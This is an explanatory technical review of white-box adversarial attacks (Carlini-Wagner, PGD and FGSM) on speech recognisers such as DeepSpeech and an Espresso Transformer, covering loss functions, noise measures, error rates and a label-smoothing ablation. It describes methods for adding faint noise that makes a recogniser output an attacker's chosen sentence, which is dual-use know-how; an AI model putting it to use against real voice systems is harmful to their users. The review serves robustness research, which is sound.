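# Carlini-Wagner and PGD attacks on speech recognition models: results across LSTM, CTC and Transformer architectures

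## Speech recognisers, adversarial noise and how both are measured

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text, and current systems do it with neural networks. Like image classifiers, these networks can be fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. An attacker can add a faint noise to a recording so that a person still hears the original sentence but the network outputs something else. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made Mozilla's version of the DeepSpeech recogniser output sentences they chose, and succeeded with every pair of recording and sentence they tried.

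Later experiments repeatedly use two algorithms. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated gradient steps on the noise, cutting it back to a fixed size limit after each step. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for noise that minimises a loss on the attacker's sentence plus the energy of the noise, and it tightens the noise limit after each success. For years researchers tried such attacks mostly on DeepSpeech and a few other baselines. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, ran both on seven models and found that Transformers were harder than LSTMs to attack with PGD but easier to attack with Carlini-Wagner.

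### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples. DeepSpeech takes 16,000 samples per second, each a signed 16-bit integer between −32,768 and 32,767. Five seconds of speech is therefore 80,000 numbers, and the attacker may change any of them.

The recogniser first makes the waveform more compact by cutting it into short frames (50 per second in DeepSpeech) and computing how much energy each frame has in each of several frequency bands. An encoder, which makes up most of the network, then turns the frames into a sequence of vectors, usually a shorter one. Each vector describes the sound around one moment in its context. An output stage converts the vectors into probabilities over tokens, which may be characters or pieces of words. The models that Olivier and Raj compared use either 31 characters or 5,000 word pieces.

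The last stage, decoding, chooses one transcript from all these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps several candidate transcripts, updates their scores at each step and picks the best at the end. Some systems add a language model, a separate network that scores the candidates as text.

Every stage up to the token probabilities is differentiable, and the attacks depend on this. During training, software computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, which measures how far the output is from the correct transcript. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and runs the same calculation for the audio samples. The derivatives must also pass through feature extraction. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, had to adjust this step in Espresso, a toolkit for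 building recognisers, before they could attack its Transformer by altering the waveform.

### Two choices, four kinds of model

LSTM and Transformer are types of layer. CTC is a way of getting text out of the encoder, and its alternative is an attention decoder. The type of layer and the way of getting text out are separate choices, though papers on attacks often list "LSTM", "CTC" and "Transformer" together as if they were three rival designs.

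An LSTM (long short-term memory) layer processes the frames in order. At each frame it combines the new input with a state carried forward from the previous frame, so information from the start of a sentence must pass through every step in between to reach the end. Many recognisers also run a second LSTM backwards over the audio to give each frame some later context. A Transformer layer carries no state. For each position it computes a weighted average over all positions, with weights that depend on their content, so the last frame can draw directly on the first. Speed was one reason for the move from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM cannot start on a frame before it has finished the previous one, as Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues point out in their survey *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2023), whereas a Transformer processes all frames in parallel.

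The second choice is how to handle the difference in length between the audio and the text. Five seconds at 50 frames per second give 250 frames, but the sentence may have only 60 characters, and nobody has marked which frames go with which character. A CTC model (connectionist temporal classification) outputs one symbol, which may be a blank, for every encoded frame. The software then merges repeated symbols and deletes the blanks. Prabhavalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the word "see". The ten frames s, blank, blank, e, e, blank, e, e, blank, blank reduce to s, e, e, because the blank in the middle keeps the two runs of e apart. Many frame sequences reduce to the same word, and training raises the sum of their probabilities. Given the encoder's output, the probabilities at one frame do not depend on the symbols at the others.

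In an attention encoder-decoder, a second network, the decoder, produces the transcript token by token. Before each token, it scores every encoded frame against the decoder's current state, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the frames. That average and the tokens so far determine the probabilities for the next token, so a wrong token early in the sentence alters the input to every later prediction. The process stops when the decoder produces a special end token. Researchers also call these models Seq2Seq, or LAS after *Listen, Attend and Spell*, a 2016 model of this kind. Transformers also use attention, but an attention decoder can sit on top of either an LSTM or a Transformer encoder.

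| | CTC output | Attention decoder |
|---|---|---|
| **LSTM layers** | DeepSpeech | Listen, Attend and Spell |
| **Transformer layers** | wav2vec 2.0 after fine-tuning | Espresso Transformer, Whisper |

Olivier and Raj attacked Whisper, an OpenAI recogniser, later the same year in *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022). The remaining model in the grid, wav2vec 2.0, is a Transformer encoder that its developers first train on speech without transcripts. The network computes one representation of the sound from low-level features and another from the surrounding context, and learns to match the two. The developers then fine-tune it on transcribed speech, usually with CTC. The grid places it in the same cell as any other Transformer trained with CTC, but a difference in robustness between the two could come from the pretraining.

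Developers do change one of these choices without changing the other. *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) describes CTC models that replace the LSTM with a Transformer encoder but keep the same training objective. The two choices still describe newer systems fairly well. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 recognisers and found that those combining Transformer decoders with Conformer encoders, which mix attention with convolution, had the lowest average error, while CTC models were faster. A third output scheme, the transducer, is popular for live transcription, but Olivier and Raj left it out because the toolkit they used had no pretrained transducer.

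That toolkit is SpeechBrain, and the row labels describe its models only loosely. The encoder in its "LSTM" systems is a CRDNN, which stacks convolutional, recurrent and fully connected layers (Ravanelli, Parcollet and colleagues, *SpeechBrain*, 2021). In the recipes for LibriSpeech, a corpus of English audiobooks, the CRDNN model has 230 million parameters and the Transformer model has 161 million. The best version of the Transformer also has a convolutional front end. Models in different rows therefore differ in more than layer type. Comparisons between columns can be cleaner. Olivier and Raj took an encoder-decoder model of each type whose encoder had also been trained with CTC, and used that encoder alone as the CTC model, so the two models share the same encoder weights.

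### What the attacker wants

Both attacks are white-box, meaning they use the model's weights and gradients. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (2022) treats white-box access as the worst case and therefore the proper test of a defence. Such access is realistic for any model whose weights are public.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the transcript is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a sentence the attacker chose in advance. Carlini and Wagner had little interest in untargeted attacks on speech, since turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" does an attacker little good. That is true of a single misspelling, but an attack that wrecks the whole transcript could, for example, get a hateful recording past a filter that works on the text.

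The Carlini-Wagner attack is always targeted, while researchers mostly use PGD untargeted. Comparing the two attacks in these forms changes both the attacker's goal and the algorithm. PGD can also be targeted, by stepping towards a chosen sentence instead of away from the true one. Żelasko and colleagues did this with random target phrases and only seven steps per recording. Their models almost never output the phrases, so the team counted the result simply as disruption.

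### Error rates

The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate (WER):

$$\text{WER} = 100 \cdot \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here N is the number of words in a reference text, and S, D and I are the numbers of words that the model substituted, deleted and inserted relative to it. True WER, which Żelasko and colleagues call ground-truth WER, uses what the speaker said as the reference. A high true WER under attack means a strong untargeted attack. Żelasko and colleagues report it next to clean WER, the error rate without any attack, because one model may already get one word in ten wrong while another gets one in twenty-five wrong.

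True WER can exceed 100%. Suppose someone says "close the door" and the model outputs "clothes of a bore to more". The model has made three substitutions, one for each spoken word, and three insertions, so the WER is 100 · 6/3 = 200%. A model that outputs nothing scores exactly 100%, since every spoken word counts as a deletion. Substitutions and deletions together cannot exceed the number of spoken words, so any excess over 100% comes from insertions. The largest value in the tables of Żelasko and colleagues is 485.7%, for a Transformer under a single-step attack with loud noise, which means the model inserted at least 3.8 words for each word spoken. A difference between 105% and 140% is weak evidence that one model is more fragile than another, because it may only reflect longer output.

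Target WER uses the same formula with the attacker's sentence as the reference, so a low value means a strong attack. Success rate is a stricter measure, the share of inputs for which the model outputs the target sentence exactly. If the model gets nine words of a ten-word target right, target WER is 10% but the attack counts as a failure. Olivier and Raj's Whisper study also required the noise to be fainter than a set level, so success rates depend on how each study defines success.

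The arrows in these papers' tables can mislead readers, because some show which direction is better for the attacker and others which is better for the defender. Olivier and Raj put a downward arrow beside target WER because a low value is good for the attack. *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech* (Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer, 2024) puts an upward arrow beside the same quantity because a high value is good for the model.

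### The size of the noise

An error rate means little without the loudness of the noise that produced it. The most common measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

where x is the recording, δ is the noise, and the norm is the square root of the summed squares of all samples. A higher SNR means fainter noise. At 40 dB the noise has 1% of the amplitude of the speech, at 20 dB it has 10%, and at 14 dB about 20%. Olivier and Raj suggest 20 dB as the point up to which noise does not disturb comprehension and 30 to 40 dB as roughly imperceptible, with the warning that human hearing does not follow such norms closely.

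The 2022 comparison by Olivier and Raj misprints this formula as log10(20‖x‖/‖δ‖), with the 20 inside the logarithm. As printed, it would give noise at 1% amplitude a value of 3.3 dB. The same page sets the noise limit at ‖x‖/10^(SNR/20), which is correct only if the 20 is in front of the logarithm, as it is in their Whisper study.

In a PGD attack, the experimenter can fix the SNR beforehand and then measure the WER, so a strong result is a high true WER at a given SNR. In a Carlini-Wagner attack, the SNR is an outcome, because the algorithm keeps reducing the noise as long as the model still outputs the target. A strong result for this attack combines a high SNR with a high success rate.

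Some studies state only a peak limit, the largest change allowed to any single sample, and their units vary. *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defences, gives limits on the 16-bit scale: 100 for the 2018 attack and 400 for two later ones. Żelasko and colleagues list limits from 0.0001 to 0.2, which make sense only for samples rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. On that scale, 100 becomes about 0.003 and 400 about 0.012. The same peak limit also disturbs a loud recording less than a quiet one, because it is not adjusted for the loudness of the speech. For the LibriSpeech recordings in their Whisper study, Olivier and Raj equate a limit of 0.005 with an average SNR of 38 dB, and 0.1 with 15 dB.

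Carlini and Wagner measured noise by its peak relative to the peak of the speech:

$$dB_x(\delta) = \max_i 20\log_{10}\delta_i - \max_i 20\log_{10}x_i$$

The result is negative whenever the noise is quieter than the speech. At their mean of −31 dB, the largest noise sample was about 2.8% as large as the largest speech sample, a difference they compare to that between a quiet room and a person talking. Pizzi and colleagues subtract the other way round, so they would write the same noise as +31 dB. Even with matching signs, this measure is not the same as SNR. If speech has a peak of 1 and a typical (root-mean-square) level of 0.1, and the added noise is at 0.01 or −0.01 throughout, the peaks differ by 40 dB but the SNR is 20 dB.

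Segmental SNR, the other common measure, cuts the recording into short frames, computes the ratio in decibels for each frame and averages the results, so pauses affect it strongly. If a loud frame has an SNR of 30 dB and a pause with the same noise has one of −10 dB, the segmental SNR is 10 dB, while the ordinary SNR over both frames is about 27 dB.

In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) attacked seven models with PGD at a fixed SNR of 25 dB and reported the other two measures for the noise. The peak-based figure stayed close to that setting, between 23.68 and 26.79 dB, but segmental SNR ranged from 6.88 to 20.09 dB. Segmental SNR varied with the corpus. It was near 20 dB for the two models tested on Aishell, a Mandarin corpus, near 15 dB for the three on LibriSpeech, and near 7 dB for the two on Common Voice, a crowdsourced collection with background noise. Models tested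 on the same corpus differed by less than 1 dB, whatever their architecture. Comparing segmental figures across these corpora would therefore show a gap of 13 dB between attacks that had the same noise budget.

These numbers do not establish whether a listener would notice the noise. *Dompteur* (2021), which proposes a defence meant to force attackers into audible noise, treats segmental SNR as a rough approximation of perceived quality and also reports listening tests with human participants.

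## The Carlini-Wagner attack on DeepSpeech, 2018

Before 2018, attackers could synthesise new sounds that a speech recogniser transcribed as a chosen command, but they could not alter an existing recording so that the recogniser output an arbitrary sentence. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues came closest in *Houdini* (2017), which attacked a model similar to DeepSpeech 2, with two convolutional layers, seven bidirectional LSTM layers and CTC output. The usual training losses only approximate the word error rate, which has no gradient to follow, so they built a new loss. It multiplies the error rate of the current output by a smooth factor that depends on how far the model's score for that output exceeds its score for the correct transcript.

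The new loss worked well for untargeted attacks. At the smallest noise limit tested, it caused a word error rate 2.3 times as high as the CTC loss did. Targeted attacks worked only roughly, and only when the target sounded like the original. For a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" and the target "a green thank saint frenzier", the model output "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded very different, the transcript was wrong but did not resemble the target. Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks are much harder on speech recognisers than on vision systems.

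Within a year of Houdini, Carlini and Wagner could make DeepSpeech transcribe audio as any target phrase, using the ordinary CTC loss that Houdini was meant to improve on. They credit their success to strong iterative optimisation. Their paper does not test Houdini on DeepSpeech, so the two results differ in model and data as well as in algorithm.

### The CTC loss

A targeted attack needs a loss function that decreases as the model's output gets closer to the target sentence. For a CTC model, the attack can use the training loss, with the target sentence as the label.

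An alignment of a sentence is any sequence of symbols and blanks, one per frame, that reduces to that sentence. The probability of an alignment is the product of its symbols' probabilities, and the probability of the sentence is the sum over all its alignments:

$$\Pr(p \mid y) = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(p,y)} \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i} \qquad\qquad \text{CTC-Loss} = -\log \Pr(p \mid y)$$

Here p is the sentence, y holds the model's probabilities, Π(p, y) is the set of alignments, and the product runs over the frames i.

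Take a model with three symbols (a, b and the blank, written "_") and a recording of three frames. The target is "ab". Five of the 27 possible sequences reduce to it:

- a a b
- a b b
- a b _
- a _ b
- _ a b

If the model assigns equal probability to all three symbols at every frame, each sequence has probability 1/27. The target then has probability 5/27, or about 0.185, and its loss is −ln(5/27), about 1.69.

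If the attacker adds noise that raises a to 0.6 at the first frame, the blank to 0.6 at the middle frame and b to 0.6 at the last, while every other symbol stays at 0.2, the probabilities of the five alignments add up to 0.408 and the loss drops to 0.90. Greedy decoding already gives "ab", so the attack has succeeded. But the loss is still well above zero, and an optimiser minimising it will keep changing the audio.

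The string "aa" does not fit into two frames because a doubled letter needs a blank between the two letters. In a real recording of 250 frames, a 60-character sentence without doubled letters has about 10^88 alignments. Dynamic programming computes the sum without listing them, by handling all alignments with a common beginning together.

### Minimising the noise

Ideally, the attacker would find the quietest noise δ for which the transcript of x + δ equals the target t. Gradient descent cannot solve the problem in this form, because the transcript changes abruptly from one text to another, with no indication of how close the next change is. Carlini and Wagner had met the same difficulty with image classifiers in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), and they used the same solution for speech. They replaced the requirement that the transcript equal t with a penalty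 for being far from t.

They also changed how the attack measures noise. They report distortion by the loudest sample, but minimising that quantity directly tends to make the search oscillate around a solution. The peak depends on one sample at a time, and when the optimiser lowers that sample another may become the loudest. They therefore minimised the energy of the noise, which involves all samples, and kept the peak only as a limit:

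$$\min_\delta \ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \text{CTC-Loss}(f(x+\delta),\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad dB_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

The attack starts with a loose limit τ and runs gradient descent until the model outputs the target. It then lowers τ and continues from there, repeating until it can no longer find a solution, and returns the last noise that worked. Carlini and Wagner do not state how far they lowered the limit each time. In their Whisper study, Olivier and Raj multiplied it by 0.7 after each success, which lowers the permitted peak by about 3 dB.

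The optimiser adjusts the whole recording at once, whereas earlier work on hidden voice commands, which sound like noise to people, built the audio frame by frame. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable, with a learning rate of 10 on the 16-bit scale and at most 5,000 iterations. One example took about an hour on a single Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card. Processing ten examples at once on the card cut this to a few minutes each, though each then needed some individual fine-tuning.

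The constant c sets the balance between reaching the target and keeping the noise down. In the image study, attacks on handwritten digits rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 they always succeeded but needed more noise, because the first steps then move toward the target regardless of the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c at which an attack still succeeds is usually the best choice, and for images they searched for it separately in each attack.

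The 2018 attack multiplies the target loss by c, but later papers often multiply the noise energy instead. Olivier and Raj apply c to the target loss in their comparison of seven models and to the noise energy in their Whisper study. *DistriBlock*, by Pizarro and colleagues, and *Watch What You Pretrain For*, by Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), also apply it to the noise energy. The two forms are equivalent if one constant is the inverse of the other, but a large c favours reaching the target in the first form and keeping the noise quiet in the second. A value of c also cannot be reused unchanged in an implementation that scales the audio samples differently, because the same noise has about a billion times more energy on the 16-bit scale than on a scale from −1 to 1.

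### The margin loss

The CTC loss falls when any part of the output becomes more like the target, including the parts that are already right. If the target is "ABCD" and the model currently outputs "ABCX", the attacker only needs to change X to D. But the loss also falls when the model becomes more confident in A, so the optimiser adds unnecessary noise to increase that confidence. Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022) noticed the same problem in *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* when they tried to change a single sound in a sentence.

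Carlini and Wagner therefore added a second stage with a different loss. For one frame with target symbol t, it is

$$\ell(y,t) = \max\left(\max_{t' \neq t} y_{t'} - y_t,\ 0\right)$$

where y holds the model's scores for the symbols. Suppose the target symbol is d with a score of 2.0, and its strongest rival is x with 3.5. The loss is 1.5. It reaches zero when d draws level with x, and from then on the frame adds nothing to the loss however confident the model becomes.

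The 2018 paper prints this formula with the subtraction reversed, as the target's score minus the best rival's. In the example, that version is zero while x is ahead and positive once d leads, so minimising it would work against the attacker. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* gives the formula in the correct order. The 2018 paper's loss for silencing a recording has the same error.

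The margin loss requires a target symbol for each frame, which the target sentence alone does not determine. Trying every alignment would take far too long, so the attack takes the finished example from the CTC stage and fixes the most probable symbol at each frame as the alignment. It then resumes gradient descent from the existing noise, using the margin loss.

The second stage also gives each frame its own constant c, because some characters are harder to produce than others. A single constant would have to be large enough for the hardest character, and so larger than necessary for the rest. Olivier and Raj later made a related change for Whisper, giving extra weight to the first token.

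These changes lowered the mean distortion from −31 to −38 dB, shrinking the loudest noise sample by a factor of about 2.2. In the image study's average case, the margin loss needed only about a fifth less noise than cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. The two gains are hard to compare because the image study measured total noise energy, not the peak. The separate constants and additional optimisation in the speech attack may also explain part of its improvement.

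The quieter examples are certain to work only against greedy decoding. With beam search, the transcripts were often closer to the target than to the original sentence but did not match it exactly. For example, suppose a recording has two frames, and at each the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the blank and 0.4 to "a". Greedy decoding picks two blanks and returns an empty transcript, which has probability 0.36. The text "a" has three alignments (a a, a _ and _ a, where _ is the blank) with a total probability of 0.64, so a beam search that adds them up returns "a". If the attacker's target is an empty transcript, the margin loss is already zero here, while raising the probability of the blanks would still lower the CTC loss.

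### Results on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test recordings from Common Voice and chose ten wrong transcripts at random as targets for each, leaving out any that could not fit into the available frames. All 1,000 attacks produced the target transcript exactly.

The noise level varied widely around its mean of −31 dB. The 95% interval runs from −15 dB, where the noise peak is 18% of the speech peak, to −45 dB, where it is about 0.6%. Longer targets needed louder noise, about 0.1 dB more for each extra character. At that rate, 60 more characters would double the noise peak. Longer original sentences seemed to make the attack easier and roughly cancelled this effect, but Carlini and Wagner could not show that the cancellation was statistically significant.

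They also tried harder and easier tasks:

| Task | Noise peak relative to the recording's peak | As a share of amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentence, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Random sentence, margin loss, greedy decoding | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Text at 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 12.6% |
| Classical music transcribed as a sentence | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech transcribed as silence | below −45 dB | below 0.6% |

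DeepSpeech can output at most 50 characters per second because it produces one symbol per frame. At that rate only one alignment exists, so the attack can use the margin loss directly. The five-second music clips needed 20,000 iterations. Long recordings are convenient starting points, possibly because silence is easy to produce. The attacker can suppress sounds that do not fit and keep a sequence that nearly matches the target, rather than create new sounds as a short recording would require.

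Adding random noise to these adversarial examples stops DeepSpeech from producing the target transcript, even when the noise is too weak to change the transcript of a normal recording. Carlini and Wagner could make examples that still worked with such noise, but they needed about 10 dB more distortion. Examples that still worked after MP3 compression needed about 15 dB more. None of their examples worked after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again.

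### Single steps and untargeted attacks

Carlini and Wagner also tested the fast gradient sign method, which changes every audio sample by the same amount in a single step, in the direction given by the gradient. The method works well on images, possibly because image classifiers behave almost linearly near a given input, but it could not make DeepSpeech output a chosen sentence. The CTC loss at first fell faster in the gradient direction than in the direction of a known adversarial example, but it soon levelled off. The target appeared in the transcript only once the loss was below 10, and the single-step method never reduced it that far.

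Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the feature extraction and the many rounds of LSTM computation, which make the output strongly non-linear. They did not test this hypothesis on a recogniser without LSTM layers. Their experiment does show that the gradient at the original recording is a poor guide to a distant target in this model, which is one reason the attack takes thousands of steps.

The single step did produce untargeted adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner called such attacks "usually not interesting" in speech, because a harmless misspelling already counts as success. Image classifiers do not have this problem, because any error puts the image in a different category. The 2018 paper reports no word error rates for the untargeted examples, so it gives little indication of how well DeepSpeech would withstand an attack meant to garble the whole transcript.

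### Later runs on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner released code for the attack, warning that it is not the code used for the paper's results. Markert and colleagues ran this public version for 1,000 iterations on English and German models in DeepSpeech 0.4.1, a later release than the one in the 2018 paper. They attacked 40 recordings per language for each type of target. Every attack succeeded when the target was about as long as the original transcript, half as long, or the original with a negation inserted. When the target was 50% longer, 39 of 40 attacks succeeded in each language. The two failures fit the finding that long targets are harder, though more iterations might have made those attacks succeed.

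Attacks on the German model generally succeeded after fewer iterations than attacks on the English model, and often with quieter noise. Language is only one possible explanation, because the German model also had a higher word error rate (15.1% against 8.26%) and its developers had trained it on far less speech.

Other researchers kept the target loss but limited the noise differently. One line of work runs the Carlini-Wagner attack first and then reshapes the noise to hide it from human hearing. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, also worked on hiding the noise, but their baseline without a model of hearing is more useful for comparing algorithms. It used PGD with a fixed limit on noise energy to lower the CTC loss of "open the door" on a DeepSpeech model they had trained themselves. The attack succeeded on all 100 LibriSpeech recordings at an average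 SNR of 27.9 dB. In this test, which covered one short phrase under greedy decoding, PGD produced the chosen sentence on an LSTM model with CTC output without an energy penalty or a shrinking limit.

Carlini-Wagner and PGD attacks can differ only slightly. Olivier and colleagues kept the Carlini-Wagner objective, including the energy penalty, but fixed the noise limit and used projected gradient steps, and they describe the result as closer to PGD. The 2018 attack differs from a targeted PGD attack mainly in that it searches for the smallest noise that still works. That search makes its SNR informative about a model, provided the optimiser has had enough steps to finish it.

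## DeepSpeech 2 and a Transformer under PGD, 2021

In 2021 Żelasko and colleagues used PGD, which keeps the noise within a fixed limit, to compare two speech recognisers. DeepSpeech 2 has convolutional and recurrent layers with CTC output, while the Espresso Transformer is an attention encoder-decoder. The Transformer made far fewer errors at moderate noise levels, but at one of those levels about half of its advantage depended on a detail of its training.

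### From one gradient step to many

PGD repeats the single step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for image classifiers. FGSM moves every audio sample by the full permitted amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient:

$$\delta = +\varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)) \ \text{(untargeted)} \qquad\qquad \delta = -\varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, t)) \ \text{(targeted)}$$

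The untargeted form raises the loss on the true transcript y, and the targeted form lowers the loss on the attacker's sentence t.

A single step can work because many small effects add up. Near the original recording the loss is roughly linear, so changing one sample by δᵢ changes the loss by about gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for that sample. If all n samples move by ε in the direction that helps the attacker, the loss changes by about εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the gradients. Five seconds of audio has 80,000 samples. Random noise of the same size changes the loss much less because its effects mostly cancel out.

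Goodfellow and colleagues expected LSTMs to be vulnerable in this way too. They list LSTMs among the networks that researchers design to behave almost linearly to make them easier to train. Carlini and Wagner, by contrast, partly blamed the LSTM layers when a single step failed to make DeepSpeech output a chosen sentence.

PGD takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual test of robustness for image classifiers. The targeted update is

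$$\delta_{k+1} = \text{clip}_\varepsilon\big(\delta_k - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x + \delta_k,\, t))\big)$$

where clip sets any value above ε to ε and any value below −ε to −ε. This clipping is the projection in the attack's name. The altered audio must also remain valid, which means between −1 and 1 in the version that *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) gives for waveforms.

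The table below works through one update for three audio samples, with a limit of 0.01 and a step of 0.002.

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 0.300 | −0.120 | 0.050 |
| Noise after five steps | 0.010 | −0.006 | 0.002 |
| Gradient of the target loss | −0.8 | 0.003 | −0.1 |
| Noise after the sixth step, before clipping | 0.012 | −0.008 | 0.004 |
| Noise after clipping | 0.010 | −0.008 | 0.004 |
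| Altered recording | 0.310 | −0.128 | 0.054 |

The update moves all three samples by 0.002, even though their gradients differ greatly in size, because it uses only the sign of each gradient. Sample 1 was already at the perturbation limit, so clipping undoes its step.

Żelasko and colleagues put a plus sign before the step in their formulas for both attacks, but their text says the step minimises the loss on the target phrase. Minimising the loss requires a minus sign, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) uses. Żelasko and colleagues' PGD formula also clips the whole altered waveform, when it should clip only the noise.

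Mądry and colleagues started PGD from random points within the perturbation limit and ran it until the loss levelled off, which took a few steps on handwritten digits and small photographs. On these datasets, 100,000 random starts for the same image ended at similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

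The 2021 speech experiment used a much shorter search, starting from the unaltered recording and taking seven steps, each one fifth of the limit. A sample can reach the limit in five steps, but moving from one end of the permitted range to the other takes ten. If the limit is 0.01 and the first three steps move a sample in the wrong direction, the remaining four leave it only 0.002 from its original value in the right direction. Żelasko and colleagues describe their own attack as weak.

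### Error rates at five noise limits

Żelasko and colleagues trained both models on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech and attacked the first 100 recordings of its clean test set. The random target phrases came from the training set and were each about as long as the true transcript. Target WER stayed near 100%, so the table gives true WER:

| Noise limit | DeepSpeech 2, FGSM | DeepSpeech 2, PGD | Espresso, FGSM | Espresso, PGD |
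|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.9% | 10.9% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 0.0001 | 14.5% | 15.2% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 0.001 | 34.6% | 46.4% | 10.2% | 7.9% |
| 0.01 | 77.9% | 97.5% | 65.3% | 22.6% |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 111.5% | 108.0% | 97.3% |
| 0.2 | 99.8% | 111.1% | 105.0% | 139.3% |

The weakest PGD attack, at a limit of 0.0001, raised DeepSpeech 2's error rate from 10.9% to 15.2%. The model came close to total failure only at 0.01. These figures do not support the claim in the paper's text that the weakest attack "completely breaks" the model.

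The gap between the models is widest at that limit, where PGD left DeepSpeech 2 with an error rate of 97.5% and Espresso with 22.6%. Their different error rates on clean speech account for only 6.5 points of this gap. DeepSpeech 2 made more errors at 0.001 than Espresso did at 0.01, a noise limit 20 dB higher. At 0.1 and above, both models failed, and their error rates differed largely because of how many extra words each one inserted.

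FGSM garbled most of a DeepSpeech 2 transcript in one step, reaching 77.9% at a perturbation limit of 0.01. The gradient at the original recording is therefore useful for finding changes that disrupt this model's output.

The experiment does not show that Espresso's advantage comes from its Transformer layers, because Espresso is also a much larger network and has an attention decoder where DeepSpeech 2 has CTC output. The attacks also targeted random phrases, which is an indirect way to cause errors.

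Later that year, Olivier and Raj (2021) ran untargeted PGD with 50 steps on DeepSpeech 2 in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*. The error rate reached 100%, the cap they set, at an SNR of 25 dB. They also used the Espresso Transformer but report PGD results only for a defended version, so their results do not show whether the gap between the undefended models would persist under a longer attack.

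### The label-smoothing ablation

PGD raised DeepSpeech 2's error rate more than FGSM did at every limit. On Espresso, FGSM raised the error rate more at limits of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, FGSM's single step raised it to 65.3%, while PGD's seven steps raised it to only 22.6%.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, treat this reversal as a sign of gradient masking, in which gradients mislead the attack and make a model look more robust than it is. PGD could have used the same noise as FGSM, because both attacks had the same limit. It would have arrived at exactly that noise if no gradient sign had changed between steps, because five steps of one fifth add up to the full limit and clipping cancels the other two. An attack that recomputes its direction at each step should therefore do at least as well as one that does not. If it does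 worse, the search has probably got stuck, and the low error rate is weak evidence that the model is robust.

Żelasko and colleagues suspected label smoothing, a training method that is part of the standard Espresso recipe. Normally the training target gives the correct token a probability of 1 and every other token 0. Label smoothing takes a share s of that probability and spreads it evenly over all K tokens:

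$$y_k^{\text{smooth}} = (1 - s)\, y_k + \frac{s}{K}$$

With five tokens and s = 0.1, the correct token gets 0.92 and each of the others 0.02. Żelasko and colleagues retrained Espresso without smoothing and repeated the attacks. At a limit of 0.01 the order changed:

| Espresso at a limit of 0.01 | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| With label smoothing | 65.3% | 22.6% |
| Without label smoothing | 22.2% | 58.6% |

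Without smoothing, seven attack steps did more damage than one, as expected. The gap in error rate under PGD between Espresso and DeepSpeech 2 at this limit shrank from 75 to 39 points. Smoothing mattered much less at a limit of 0.001, where PGD raised Espresso's error rate to 11.5% without smoothing and 7.9% with it, compared with 46.4% for DeepSpeech 2.

An attacker is free to choose whichever attack works better, so a fairer comparison takes the higher of the FGSM and PGD results for each model:

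| Noise limit | Espresso with smoothing | Espresso without smoothing | DeepSpeech 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4.7% | 4.9% | 15.2% |
| 0.001 | 10.2% | 11.5% | 46.4% |
| 0.01 | 65.3% | 58.6% | 97.5% |
| 0.1 | 108.0% | 108.2% | 111.5% |

By this measure, smoothing gave Espresso almost no protection. The Transformer still did better than DeepSpeech 2. With smoothing, the difference was 32 points at a limit of 0.01.

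The study does not show why PGD failed on the smoothed model. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, offer an explanation based on image classifiers. Ordinary training keeps pushing the correct label's score further above the others, while smoothed targets penalise a large lead and so keep the scores closer together. In their models, scores ranged from about −5 to 15 without smoothing and from −0.08 to 0.7 with smoothing at s = 0.9. They argue that smoothing also changes the direction of the gradients, so that PGD often settles on a local optimum that the model still classifies correctly.

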